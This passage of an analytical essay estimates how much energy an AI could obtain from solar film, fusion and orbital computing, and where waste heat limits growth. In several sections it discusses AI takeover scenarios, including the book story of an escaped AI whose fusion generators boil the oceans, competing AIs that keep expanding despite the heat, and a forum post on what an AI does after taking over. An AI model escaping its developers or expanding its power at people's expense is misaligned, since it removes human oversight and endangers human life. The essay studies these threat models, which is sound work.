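| Film, after those losses | 680,000 km² | 38 million km² |
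| Share of the world's land, after losses | 0.5% | 25% |
| Film waste each year, before losses | 45 million tonnes | 2.5 billion tonnes |
| Film waste each year, after losses | 68 million tonnes | 3.8 billion tonnes |

Supplying 18 TW, about as much as humanity uses now, would take enough film to cover an area slightly smaller than Texas. The silicon solar farms described earlier would need about twice that area for the same steady power, because they have gaps between rows. Those gaps let grass grow and rain reach the soil. Under a continuous film, most plants would die, and rain would run off the edges and wash soil away.

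A petawatt system would cover a quarter of the world's land. An AI would run out of empty desert long before finishing one, and would then have to take farmland and forest or build at sea.

The next table gives the materials for the complete system, in millions of tonnes.

| Material | 18 TW | 1 PW | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 27,500 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 16 | 880 | 980 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 260 | 140 |
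| Iodine | 1.6 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 61 | 95 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 12 | 6 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0.19 or less |

Caesium and iodine, which both go into the perovskite layers, would run short first, at around 60 to 70 TW. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and other perovskites may work without caesium. Tin and nickel reserves would run out at about 500 TW. These shortages would force changes to the design but probably wouldn't stop growth before a shortage of land did.

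The totals cover building the system once. Without recycling, replacing an 18 TW system every year would use up today's iodine reserves in four years and copper reserves in about 60. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to recycle metals, and old cables and converters are much richer in copper than ore is.

The batteries would weigh much more than the film. An 18 TW system would need about 520 million tonnes of them, mostly iron ore, which the AI could reuse. They would also hold about 54 million tonnes of potassium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that could seriously damage rivers and soil if it leaked.

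The film would be harder to recycle because it is made of many thin layers stuck together. Burning its plastic would release about 145 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 18 TW, less than 1% of present emissions. At 1 PW it would release 8 billion tonnes a year, about a fifth of present fossil-fuel emissions.

Torn film could also leave lead in the soil. Each square metre of film contains about 1.6 grams of lead, in compounds that partly dissolve in water. If all of it leaked into the top 10 cm of soil, it would add about 11 milligrams per kilogram, roughly half of what soil naturally contains. One damaged sheet would do little harm, but an AI that laid new film on the same ground every year and left the old pieces behind could double the soil's lead in about two years.

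## When could fusion contribute?

Binder left fusion out of his self-building energy supply, partly because he expects the plants to take a long time to build. An AI that wanted fusion power now could only sign contracts for plants that don't exist yet, as Google and Microsoft have done.

### From hot fuel to electricity

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. Most projects heat deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. A tokamak uses strong magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber. Laser machines instead crush a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

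Deuterium and tritium fuse into helium and a neutron. The neutron carries about four-fifths of the energy, and magnets can't hold it because it has no electric charge. A power plant has to catch the neutron in a blanket, a thick layer around the chamber. The blanket heats up and passes the heat to a turbine.

The blanket also has to make new tritium. It contains lithium, which splits into helium and tritium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or hit something else. Designers make up for these losses with beryllium or lead, whose nuclei sometimes release two neutrons when one hits them.

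Physicists write Q for the fusion energy a plasma releases, divided by the energy used to heat it. A Q above 1 doesn't mean that the plant makes more electricity than it uses. Suppose the heaters turn half of their electricity into heat in the plasma, and the turbine turns 40% of all the heat into electricity. For each unit of heating, Q + 1 units of heat come out, and the heaters use two units of electricity. The plant breaks even when

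0.4 × (Q + 1) = 2

which gives a Q of 4. Pumps and refrigeration raise the requirement, so a useful plant probably needs 10 or more.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has the only machine that has passed a Q of 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). It first did so in December 2022. In April 2025, one of its shots released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 4. But *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) reports that the lasers draw roughly 100 times as much energy from the grid as they deliver. By the same arithmetic, a plant with such lasers would need a Q of about 250.

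The highest Q for any tokamak is still about 0.67, which JET in Britain reached in 1997. Nobody has built a full-scale blanket, and the plasma physicist Daniel Jassby told Becker that nobody had ever generated electricity from fusion neutrons.

### SPARC and ARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its new superconducting magnets produce much stronger fields than older ones of the same size. With other conditions unchanged, doubling the field gives sixteen times as much fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma, so SPARC can be small. The company designed it for a Q above 10. It could release up to 140 MW in 10-second bursts, according to IET's *First component installed in commercial fusion plant ahead of 2027 energy generation*, but it has no blanket and won't generate electricity.

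In January 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' marketing chief said SPARC was roughly 70% complete and promised to turn it on in 2027, according to Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). By July it was about 80% complete, and the chief executive didn't say when it would be finished, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. In August Shankland, who works for the company, wrote that it would start operating "in coming months". At ten percentage points in seven months, assembly would finish in the second half of 2027.

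Operators will then raise the power gradually. Alberto Loarte, head of science at the international tokamak ITER, told Becker that fusion machines have taken 10 to 15 years to get close to their best performance. But SPARC can pass a Q of 1 while performing far below its design.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' first power plant, ARC, is to follow in Virginia. In June the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). By their calculations, 1.1 GW of fusion power would yield 400 MW of net electricity, which the company hopes to deliver in the early 2030s. But the papers examine the plasma, and engineers have the least experience with the blanket and tritium systems.

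### Helion and Microsoft

Helion, a company in Washington State, aims to generate electricity without a turbine. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current through the coils. Helion ultimately wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a rare form of helium, because that reaction releases its energy in charged particles instead of neutrons.

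Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* explains that a machine that recovers nearly all its input energy can in principle produce net electricity even with a Q below 1, because fusion only has to supply more electricity than the circuits lose. These losses are 5 to 10% of the electricity passing through, and the chief executive, David Kirtley, says that halving them could double a plant's output, according to *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026). Halving the losses would double output only if fusion supplied one and a half times as much electricity as the circuits now lose. The plant's current net output would then be only 2.5 to 5% of the electricity in circulation, and a plasma that performed slightly worse than expected would eliminate it.

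Some physicists expect it to be more than slightly disappointing. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, describes two critical papers from this year. Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris, Helion's current prototype, probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel nuclei probably wouldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. Polaris has reached 150 million °C, against the 250 to 300 million that Helion says a commercial plant needs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*

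In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant called Orion, which was to come online by 2028 and reach 50 MW a year later, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. In July 2025, Helion (2025) still said it was on track to provide energy by 2028. Helion now promises only "initial operations beginning in 2028" in *The world's first fusion power plant*. An executive said this summer that Orion would not reach 50 MW that year, and Neuhauser reports that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. That is close to the original schedule for full power, but it is no longer clear that Microsoft will get any electricity in 2028.

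| Milestone | Earlier date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITER starts operating | 2016 | About 2034 |
| SPARC starts operating | 2025, then 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Polaris demonstrates net electricity | 2024 | Goal replaced by "electricity from fusion" |
| Orion supplies Microsoft | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028 |

The replacement goal for Polaris is much easier. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* defines it as turning some of the fusion energy into electricity, even if the machine uses more electricity than it makes.

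The US Department of Energy's fusion roadmap of October 2025 aims for commercial fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s. Under the plan, private companies would build the plants and the government would pay for research on materials, blankets and tritium. Even if ARC and Orion both meet their targets, together they would add 0.45 GW, less than half of what one large AI data centre uses.

### Would a superintelligence be faster?

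One reader of Binder's series replied that if several superintelligent AIs existed, one of them would probably develop a viable form of fusion with a short energy payback time. Binder assumes that fusion plants will stay large and therefore take years to build, while the reader assumes that a better design exists and that enough intelligence can find it.

Payback time turns out to matter less than either view might suggest. Suppose ARC needed as much steel and concrete as a large fission plant. Producing those materials and building the plant would take very roughly 3 petajoules (a petajoule is 10¹⁵ joules), which 400 MW returns in three months. If plants appeared instantly, the supply could double every two months. If builders spend all that energy at the start and then wait L years for the plant, the growth rate g satisfies

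0.24 × g × e^(gL) = 1

where 0.24 is the payback time in years. With a four-year build, the doubling time is 16 months. A payback time ten times shorter would reduce that to nine months, but a one-year build would reduce it to seven. A clever design would therefore have to be quick to build, not just cheap in energy.

Physics limits how small a fusion plant can be, however intelligent its designer. Stopping the neutrons and making tritium takes roughly a metre of blanket and shielding on every side. Shrinking the chamber without reducing its power also sends more heat and neutrons through each square metre of wall. Helion's fuel would avoid most of the neutrons, but it needs higher temperatures, at which the plasma loses more energy as radiation. The dispute about Polaris is partly over whether this approach can work at all.

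Other obstacles are engineering problems, on which an AI could plausibly save years. It could design magnets, control unstable plasmas and plan maintenance. It would still need experiments, because even the best simulations haven't made NIF reliable. Neutrons make metals porous over time, and no facility can yet test materials under the conditions inside a working reactor. An AI could build such a facility and run many tests in parallel, but showing that a wall will last five years requires a long test or a much stronger neutron source.

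Small machines make experiments faster. Cambridge Heavy Industries, an American start-up, has a tabletop laser device that can run 50 to 80 experiments a day, according to an Inc. Russia report based on TechCrunch. The report doesn't give the device's energy yield, and the company expects to need about ten years to build a power plant. In 2023, Helion presented a design for a 50 MW plant that would occupy 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres). If that design worked, factories might mass-produce such plants, and Binder's objection would be much weaker.

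For now his view has more evidence behind it, because it fits every fusion machine that has come close to producing useful energy. The opposing view could still prove right, since no known law of physics forbids a compact plant, but it gives no basis for predicting when one could be built.

### The first tritium

Producing a gigawatt of fusion power for a year burns 56 kg of tritium. ARC would burn 62 kg a year, or about 170 grams a day. Inc. Russia puts the world's stock at about 40 kg, which would run ARC for less than eight months if the plant bred none of its own. It also says that plants need only grams a year, but that can only refer to top-ups for a plant that already breeds nearly all its own tritium.

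Every new plant also needs a starting stock of tritium, because only a small share burns each time the fuel passes through the plasma, and the rest sits in pumps, pipes and purification equipment before it can return. Estimates of the starting stock range from under 1 kg for compact designs to around 10 kg. If each plant needed 3 kg, the world's stock would be enough to start 13 plants like ARC, with a combined output of 5 GW.

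After that, plants could multiply only as fast as they bred spare tritium. The breeding ratio B is the number of tritium nuclei a plant makes for each one it burns. Tritium also decays, losing half its amount every 12.3 years, or about 5.6% a year. If each plant needs a starting stock of S kilograms, the fleet's doubling time in years is

0.69 × S ÷ (62 × (B − 1) − 0.056 × S)

| Starting stock | B = 1.02 | B = 1.05 | B = 1.10 |
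|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 7 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 3 kg | 2 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10 kg | 10 years | 2.8 years | 15 months |

These figures assume that plants run all year and that builders finish each new plant as soon as its fuel is ready. With a 3 kg stock and a ratio of 1.05, growing from 5 GW to a terawatt would take more than five years. At a ratio of 1.02 it would take 15 years. If the ratio were below 1, operators would have to keep buying fuel for every plant, and that fuel costs about $30,000 a gram.

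An AI with data-centre revenues could afford the entire tritium stock, which would cost $1.2 billion at that price, but existing sources produce only a few kilograms a year. Heavy-water fission reactors make tritium as a by-product, and other reactors can make it from lithium rods. An AI could also start a fusion plant on deuterium alone, which would produce some tritium while the plant ran at much lower power.

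Builders would also run short of superconducting tape. Commonwealth has ordered more than 10,000 km of it for its power plants, in what it believes is the largest order of its kind, according to Volny.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*. If that is enough for one plant, a terawatt would take 2,500 such orders.

### Fuel, radioactivity and water

Fusion plants would need very little fuel, no uranium mines, and probably no more land than fission plants. They would need more material for their blankets, the layer surrounding the plasma, than for fuel. Commonwealth plans to use a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine for this layer. The table assumes 500 tonnes of salt for each 400 MW plant.

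| | For 1 GW of electricity | For 1 TW | World today, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium burned each year | 100 kg | 100 t | |
| Lithium-6 used up each year | 300 kg | 300 t | |
| Lithium held in blankets | 175 t | 175,000 t | about 300,000 t mined |
| Beryllium held in blankets | 110 t | 110,000 t | about 350 t mined |

Beryllium would run short first, because a terawatt of fusion power would require about as much as geologists have identified worldwide. Beryllium dust causes an incurable lung disease. Other blanket designs could use lead instead.

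Lithium is more plentiful, but blankets work best with lithium-6, which makes up only about 7% of natural lithium. A fusion industry would need a cleaner process than the one the United States once used to separate lithium-6 for hydrogen bombs. That process used mercury, and the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, released about 100 tonnes of it into a nearby creek.

Fusion produces no spent uranium fuel, but its neutrons make the reactor's steel radioactive. Crews would have to replace the inner parts by remote control every few years. Special steels could lose most of their radioactivity within about a century, but common impurities such as niobium stay radioactive for much longer. Turning the machine off stops the neutrons but not the radiation from parts they have already made radioactive, although Helion's *Contact us* says that the radiation stops. Even Helion's fuel produces some neutrons,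 because deuterium also fuses with itself.

A fusion plant can't melt down like a fission reactor, because the plasma holds less than a gram of fuel and goes out when disturbed. The more serious hazard is the tritium in the rest of the plant. Tritium passes through hot metal, and once it forms water, living things absorb it. If ARC leaked 0.01% of the tritium it burned, it would release about 6 grams a year, 100 times the yearly limit for the treated water that Japan discharges at Fukushima. But that limit is very strict, and the French nuclear fuel plant at La Hague releases several times as much as ARC would.

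Regulators are less strict with fusion than with fission. According to Helion (2026), Washington State granted the company's Orion fusion plant licences for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions in June 2026, before Helion had shown that its machine could generate electricity. An AI might therefore get permission for a fusion plant sooner than for a fission reactor.

Fusion plants that use steam turbines would need nearly as much cooling as fission plants. ARC would release at least 700 MW of heat to deliver 400 MW of electricity. With cooling towers, a gigawatt of such plants would evaporate around 19 billion litres of water a year, so a large fusion fleet would probably have to be built by the sea or use air cooling.

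## At what scale does heat itself become the limit?

Cooling towers and rivers carry heat away from a power plant, but the heat stays on the Earth. The plant's electricity also turns into heat, in chips, motors and wires. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating infrared light into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Even a power supply with no emissions would therefore warm the planet if it grew large enough.

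### From watts to degrees

Radiative forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre of its surface. The surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the 18 TW that people use adds

1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.035 W/m²

and a petawatt would add about 2. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's figure at 0.04, against 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. The heat is much more concentrated in some places. It averages 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, according to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*.

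Doubling the CO2 in the air causes a forcing of about 3.9 W/m², and the IPCC's best estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, present energy use warms the planet by 0.03°C, and using a petawatt would warm it by 1.5°C, or 1.3 to 2°C across the IPCC's likely range.

Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula that would give only 0.6°C of warming for a petawatt. It assumes the atmosphere stays the same, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. They acknowledge that the formula probably underestimates the warming.

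The oceans would delay most of the warming. At first, a petawatt of heat would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 0.2°C a year. An AI whose energy supply doubled every few weeks could pass a petawatt before anyone had measured much warming.

### Extra heat for each watt of electricity

A reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts of heat for each watt it delivers, 2 at the plant and 1 where somebody uses the electricity. The fusion plant ARC would add about 2.75 watts, because it would need 1.1 GW of fusion power to deliver 400 MW. A fusion machine that made electricity without a turbine could add less, but no less than 1 watt.

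Solar works differently because the sunlight was already arriving. Only the light that the ground would have reflected counts as extra heat. In a sunny place, a square metre receives an average of 200 watts and a good panel delivers 40. Using the albedos given earlier, 0.35 for bright sand and 0.07 for a panel, the extra heat is

(0.35 − 0.07) × 200 = 56 watts

or 1.4 watts for each watt of electricity. A forest has an albedo of only 0.12, so panels that replaced it would add 10 watts per square metre, or 0.25 per watt of electricity. These figures already include the heat from the chips. They are slightly too high, because clouds and air would have stopped some of the reflected light from reaching space.

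| Source | Extra heat per watt of electricity | Forcing at 1 PW of electricity | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 3 W | 5.9 W/m² | 4.5°C |
| Fusion with a steam turbine | 2.75 W | 5.4 W/m² | 4.1°C |
| Solar on bright desert | 1.4 W | 2.7 W/m² | 2.1°C |
| Solar on grassland | 0.65 W | 1.3 W/m² | 1.0°C |
| Solar on forest | 0.25 W | 0.5 W/m² | 0.4°C |

The desert row is partly hypothetical, since a petawatt would need 25 million square kilometres of panels and the Sahara has about 9 million. In Binder's system with batteries and a 1,000 km power line, storage and transmission losses raise the panel area by half. Desert solar would then add about 2.1 watts of heat per watt delivered, which isn't far below fission.

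The forest row looks good only because it leaves out the lost cooling from evaporation and the carbon the trees would release. Panels floating on the sea would add almost no heat, because open water is about as dark as they are.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that is already flowing. For solar, that is true only where the panels cover dark surfaces. The paper also suggests that AI could offset its own heat by cutting waste elsewhere in the economy. But people use less than 20 TW in total, so eliminating all of that use would offset less than 2% of a petawatt.

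### Why carbon dioxide overtakes the flame

A gas or coal plant adds 2 to 3 watts of direct heat per watt of electricity, about as much as a reactor. It also releases CO2, which keeps trapping heat long after the fuel has burned.

At today's concentration, each kilogram of CO2 in the air traps heat at a rate of roughly 0.8 watts. Burning enough gas for a kilowatt-hour of heat releases 0.18 kg of CO2, which traps about 0.14 watts. The trapped heat equals the heat from burning the gas after nine or ten months. Coal releases nearly twice as much CO2 for the same heat, so it takes about five months.

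Zhang and Caldeira (2015), in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing*, calculated an even faster crossover. After a plant has run continuously for 95 days on coal or 161 days on gas, its accumulated CO2 traps more heat than the fuel releases, according to Climate Central (2015). Those times would fit air with the pre-industrial level of CO2, in which each extra kilogram traps about 50% more heat than it does now. Over its lifetime in the air, the CO2 traps more than 100,000 times the heat released by burning the fuel.

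After ten years of operation, a terawatt of simple-cycle turbines would release about 3 TW of heat directly, while the CO2 they had emitted would trap more than 20 TW. Fossil fuels would run out before their direct heat mattered much, since the reserves would last only 15 months at a petawatt. Waste heat therefore mainly limits fission, fusion and very large solar fields.

### How soon growth would reach the limit

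Scientists have warned about waste heat since at least the 1960s. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, people would produce heat comparable to the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson made a rough estimate after a 2007 seminar on climate change (Common Dreams, 2009), which Balbi and Lingam summarise as about 10°C of warming in 350 years if present trends continued. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years.

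Balbi and Lingam asked how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable if its energy use kept growing. Warming of around 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse, around 12°C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals, and around 42°C could cause the oceans to start escaping to space. They found that a planet whose energy use grew by 1% a year would lose its liquid water in under 1,000 years. Making its machines ten times more efficient would delay this by only about 230 years, the time energy use takes to grow tenfold at that rate.

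These papers assume that energy use grows at roughly the pace of the industrial era, but the same arithmetic works for any pace. Warming of 6°C takes a forcing of about 8 W/m², or 4 PW of heat across the Earth's surface. Starting from 20 TW, energy use would reach that level after between seven and eight doublings.

| Growth | Doubling time | Time from 20 TW to 4 PW |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 530 years |
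| 2.3% a year | 30 years | 230 years |
| Robot factories that double yearly | 1 year | under 8 years |
| Binder's solar system with delays | 16 days | 4 months |

The last row counts every watt as extra heat, so solar panels over dark ground would take a little longer to reach that level, but they would run out of land first. An economy that doubled every year would reach the heat limit within the working life of its first solar panels.

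Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades. That seems too soon unless growth speeds up a great deal. Data centres now use 55 GW on average, or about 0.0001 W per square metre of Earth's surface, and their use would have to double 14 times to reach a petawatt. For now, equipment and permits limit growth much more than heat does.

### Could fusion plants boil the oceans?

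An extreme version of this problem appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligent AI with present methods would kill everyone. The book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its developers. In The Spectator's account, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet heats to temperatures that only machines can stand.

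Enough heat can cause what climate scientists call a runaway greenhouse. Normally, a warmer planet radiates more heat, which stops the warming. But warming also adds water vapour to the air, and eventually the vapour blocks nearly all infrared light from the ground. Only the upper air then radiates into space, and its temperature barely changes however hot the ground gets. The planet keeps warming if it receives more heat than this upper layer can radiate.

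*The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) puts the limit for a planet of the Earth's mass at 280 to 310 W/m². The paper studies planets that heat up inside as their stars' gravity stretches and squeezes them, and it counts this heat the same way as absorbed sunlight. Heat from power plants would count the same way. The Earth now absorbs about 239 W/m² of sunlight, which leaves 41 to 71 W/m², or 21 to 36 PW over the Earth's whole surface.

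The true threshold could be lower, because a warmer Earth would have less ice and more water vapour and would absorb more sunlight. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) describes a three-dimensional simulation of the whole planet. The runaway began when average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere rose from 341 to about 375 W/m². The Earth reflects around 30% of that light, so the increase amounts to 24 W/m² of extra heat, or 12 PW. The study is famous for raising the sunlight threshold, because dry air over the subtropics lets more heat escape than in simpler models. The equivalent amount of waste heat is still low because the simulation includes the effects of melting ice and extra vapour.

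The Earth could therefore no longer shed its heat if energy use reached a threshold somewhere between 12 and 36 PW, or 600 to 1,800 times what people use now. Clouds are the largest uncertainty. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) warns that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

Even past the limit, the oceans would boil away slowly. They hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water, and heating and evaporating it all would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. With 10 PW more heat than the planet could radiate, the oceans would take more than 11,000 years to boil away. Boiling them away in a century would require an excess of about 1,100 PW, or 57,000 times present energy use.

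Goldblatt and Watson explain that some of the sea would stay liquid until the surface reached 374°C, because the steam would add to the air pressure and raise the boiling point above 100°C. The warming would stop only at about 1,100°C, when the ground would glow strongly enough for its light to pass through the vapour.

An extra 20 PW would at first warm the top 100 metres of ocean by more than 4°C a year, so the planet would become unlivable for people within several years, long before the oceans lost much of their water.

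Fusing the deuterium in seawater with itself would release thousands of times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans, so a lack of fuel wouldn't prevent this. The uranium in the sea would release only about a tenth of the energy needed, even if breeder reactors used all of it. Solar panels on the ground couldn't do it either. Covering the whole planet with them, oceans included, would add very roughly 10 W/m², because the surface already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. That would cause about 8°C of warming, which would be catastrophic but probably wouldn't lead to runaway warming.

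The speed is the weakest part of the story. Generators that started at 1 GW and doubled every hour would pass the heat limit in about a day. Binder's fastest design takes about a week to double, and any known fusion machine would need too much shielding to be tiny. An AI that doubled its energy use every year would take nine to eleven years to go from humanity's present energy use to the limit.

An AI also probably wouldn't want to go that far. Chips fail when they get too hot, and heat engines need somewhere cool to send their waste heat. A perfect engine running at 550°C turns 63% of its heat into work if its surroundings are at 30°C, but only 55% if they are at 100°C. An AI could try to keep the Earth cool by reflecting sunlight. Offsetting 1 PW of heat would require reducing absorbed sunlight by just under 1%. Offsetting 12 PW would require a reduction of about 10%, which would harm plants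 everywhere. Goldblatt and Watson also point out that reflective particles fall out of the air quickly and that shades in space might need too much maintenance.

An AI that cared about its own machines would thus have reason to stop adding generators well before the oceans boiled. That wouldn't protect people, because machines can work at temperatures that would kill us. Several competing AIs might not stop at all, since each would gain from its own generators while sharing the heat with the others.

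### Moving the computers into orbit

According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Carl Shulman, waste heat is the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around and will probably push economic activity off the planet. Computers are easy to move because they only have to send data back. Shulman says the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to release heat as Earth.

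He also thinks that capturing 10 to 20 PW of sunlight, the share he imagines, would come close to the most energy the planet could sustainably use. That is plausible only for solar power. At 40 watts per square metre, the panels would cover between half and nearly all of the Earth's surface. Reactors delivering the same electricity would release 30 to 60 PW of heat, probably enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect.

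Companies are interested in orbit for more immediate reasons, mainly constant sunlight and the difficulty of finding power on the ground. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. It expected orbital computing to compete on energy costs if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which it thought could happen by the mid-2030s. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has talked of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, which would add 100 GW annually.

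Solar panels need hardly any batteries in orbits that stay in sunlight nearly all the time. A gigawatt would take about 3.3 square kilometres of panels there, compared with 73 for the solar farm in West Texas. Cooling is harder, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu expect orbiting chip clusters to need radiators spanning several square kilometres. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off roughly 1,250 watts per square metre from both sides combined, so in ideal conditions a gigawatt of chips would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, roughly a quarter of the panel area.

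Computing in low orbit would still heat the Earth, although Zhu and Zhu describe orbit as a "thermal quarantine zone". From 650 km up, the Earth fills almost 30% of the sky, and a panel standing edge-on to it radiates about a quarter of its heat toward it. The panel absorbs around 4 watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity and eventually radiates all 4, so about 1 watt would reach the Earth for every watt of computing. The upper air would absorb some of that and radiate it back into space, but petawatts of computing would still have to go much higher. At 36,000 km, less than 1% of the heat would reach the Earth.

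Sending the power down to the ground wouldn't avoid the problem either, because the electricity would become heat on Earth, in addition to the sunlight already arriving.

### The launch burden

Zhu and Zhu also warn that each launch releases heat that the satellite has to offset, but this would take less than a year of the satellite's roughly five-year life. Suppose a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites, roughly what SpaceX intends for Starship. The fuel releases about 50 terajoules. The satellites would use that much energy in about two months at Musk's 100 kW per tonne, or in about ten months at a more cautious 20 kW per tonne.

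The number of launches is a much bigger problem, even at Musk's figure:

| Computing power in orbit | Mass | Launches | Methane burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 10,000 t | 100 | 100,000 t |
| 1 TW | 10 million t | 100,000 | 100 million t |
| 1 PW | 10 billion t | 100 million | 100 billion t |

Launching a terawatt over ten years would take 27 Starship flights a day. There are now about 300 orbital launches a year worldwide, mostly with much smaller rockets. Rockets also release water vapour and soot high in the atmosphere, where they last longer than near the ground.

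Old satellites burn up when they fall back into the atmosphere. If each satellite lasted five years, a fleet generating a terawatt in total would bring down 2 million tonnes of material a year, over 100 times as much as natural meteors and dust. Much of it would become tiny particles of metal oxide, which could damage the ozone layer. Nobody has studied quantities near this large.

Launching a petawatt of satellites from the Earth would burn about 70% of the world's gas reserves and release 275 billion tonnes of CO2, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.1°C. Replacing the satellites every five years would take the same amount of gas each time, and too little would be left for even the first replacement. An AI could make methane from air and water with solar power, but it would probably do better to mine the Moon or asteroids and build most of the satellites in space. Until it had factories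 there, it could put into orbit only a small share of the computers it could build on the ground.

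## In what order would an AI tap these sources?

Until it had factories in space, an AI would have to get nearly all its power on Earth. Its first source would depend on whether it had to buy power like a company, had a government's help, ran its own factories or had technology that nobody has today. Most writers on the subject assume only one of these situations, which explains much of their disagreement.

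### Who favours which source

Solar has the most detailed support. Binder compared it with fossil fuels and fission before he designed his film, and Handmer estimated the cost of panels and batteries for a data centre. Neither was writing about a hostile AI. Handmer's company depends on cheap solar power, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *China is killing the US on energy*, the host called his views contrarian.

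Shulman also favoured solar in a 2020 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, again without assuming a hostile AI. Panels already generated the energy used to make them in about a year, but energy was only a small part of their cost. If energy makes up 20% of the cost, halving its price makes new panels 10% cheaper, and feeding that saving back into production lowers the cost by only another 1%. Most of the remaining cost is for workers and machinery. If robots did the work and built the machinery, solar power could grow nearly as fast as its energy payback time allowed.

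According to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, the economist Derek Lemoine reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks automated production could let solar power support potentially unlimited growth, whereas growth based on oil stalls once wells yield too little energy to justify drilling. Cheap panels alone haven't been enough to keep solar installations rising. *Radical Energy Abundance* put solar's growth in 2023 at 40 to 50% a year and argued that falling prices were creating plenty of new demand, but installations fell in 2026.

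The argument for fission is much thinner. It comes from *First thing AI will do when it takes over*, a post of a few paragraphs on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. In the post, the AI wants to become smarter, which takes energy, and it sees that only a lack of trust and coordination stops people from building reactors. The post gives no costs or construction times, and it calls fusion "probably a solved problem modulo ambition". Its author also thinks the AI would need human-built power plants only for a short time, which makes fission an odd choice because even the fastest reactor projects take three years.

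Yudkowsky and Soares, who chose fusion for their story, imagine an AI that is dangerous without being hateful. Soares told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that an AI could kill people as a side effect, as builders kill ants when putting up a skyscraper. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the AI in the book turns the planet into factories, solar panels and computers after the oceans have boiled. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody can say which technology a superintelligence would use, just as an Aztec warrior couldn't have understood a gun.

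The story is therefore weak evidence for fusion, and Yudkowsky isn't committed to it. In another essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors. The AI would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight, but he expects it not to leave one.

### Buying through companies and markets

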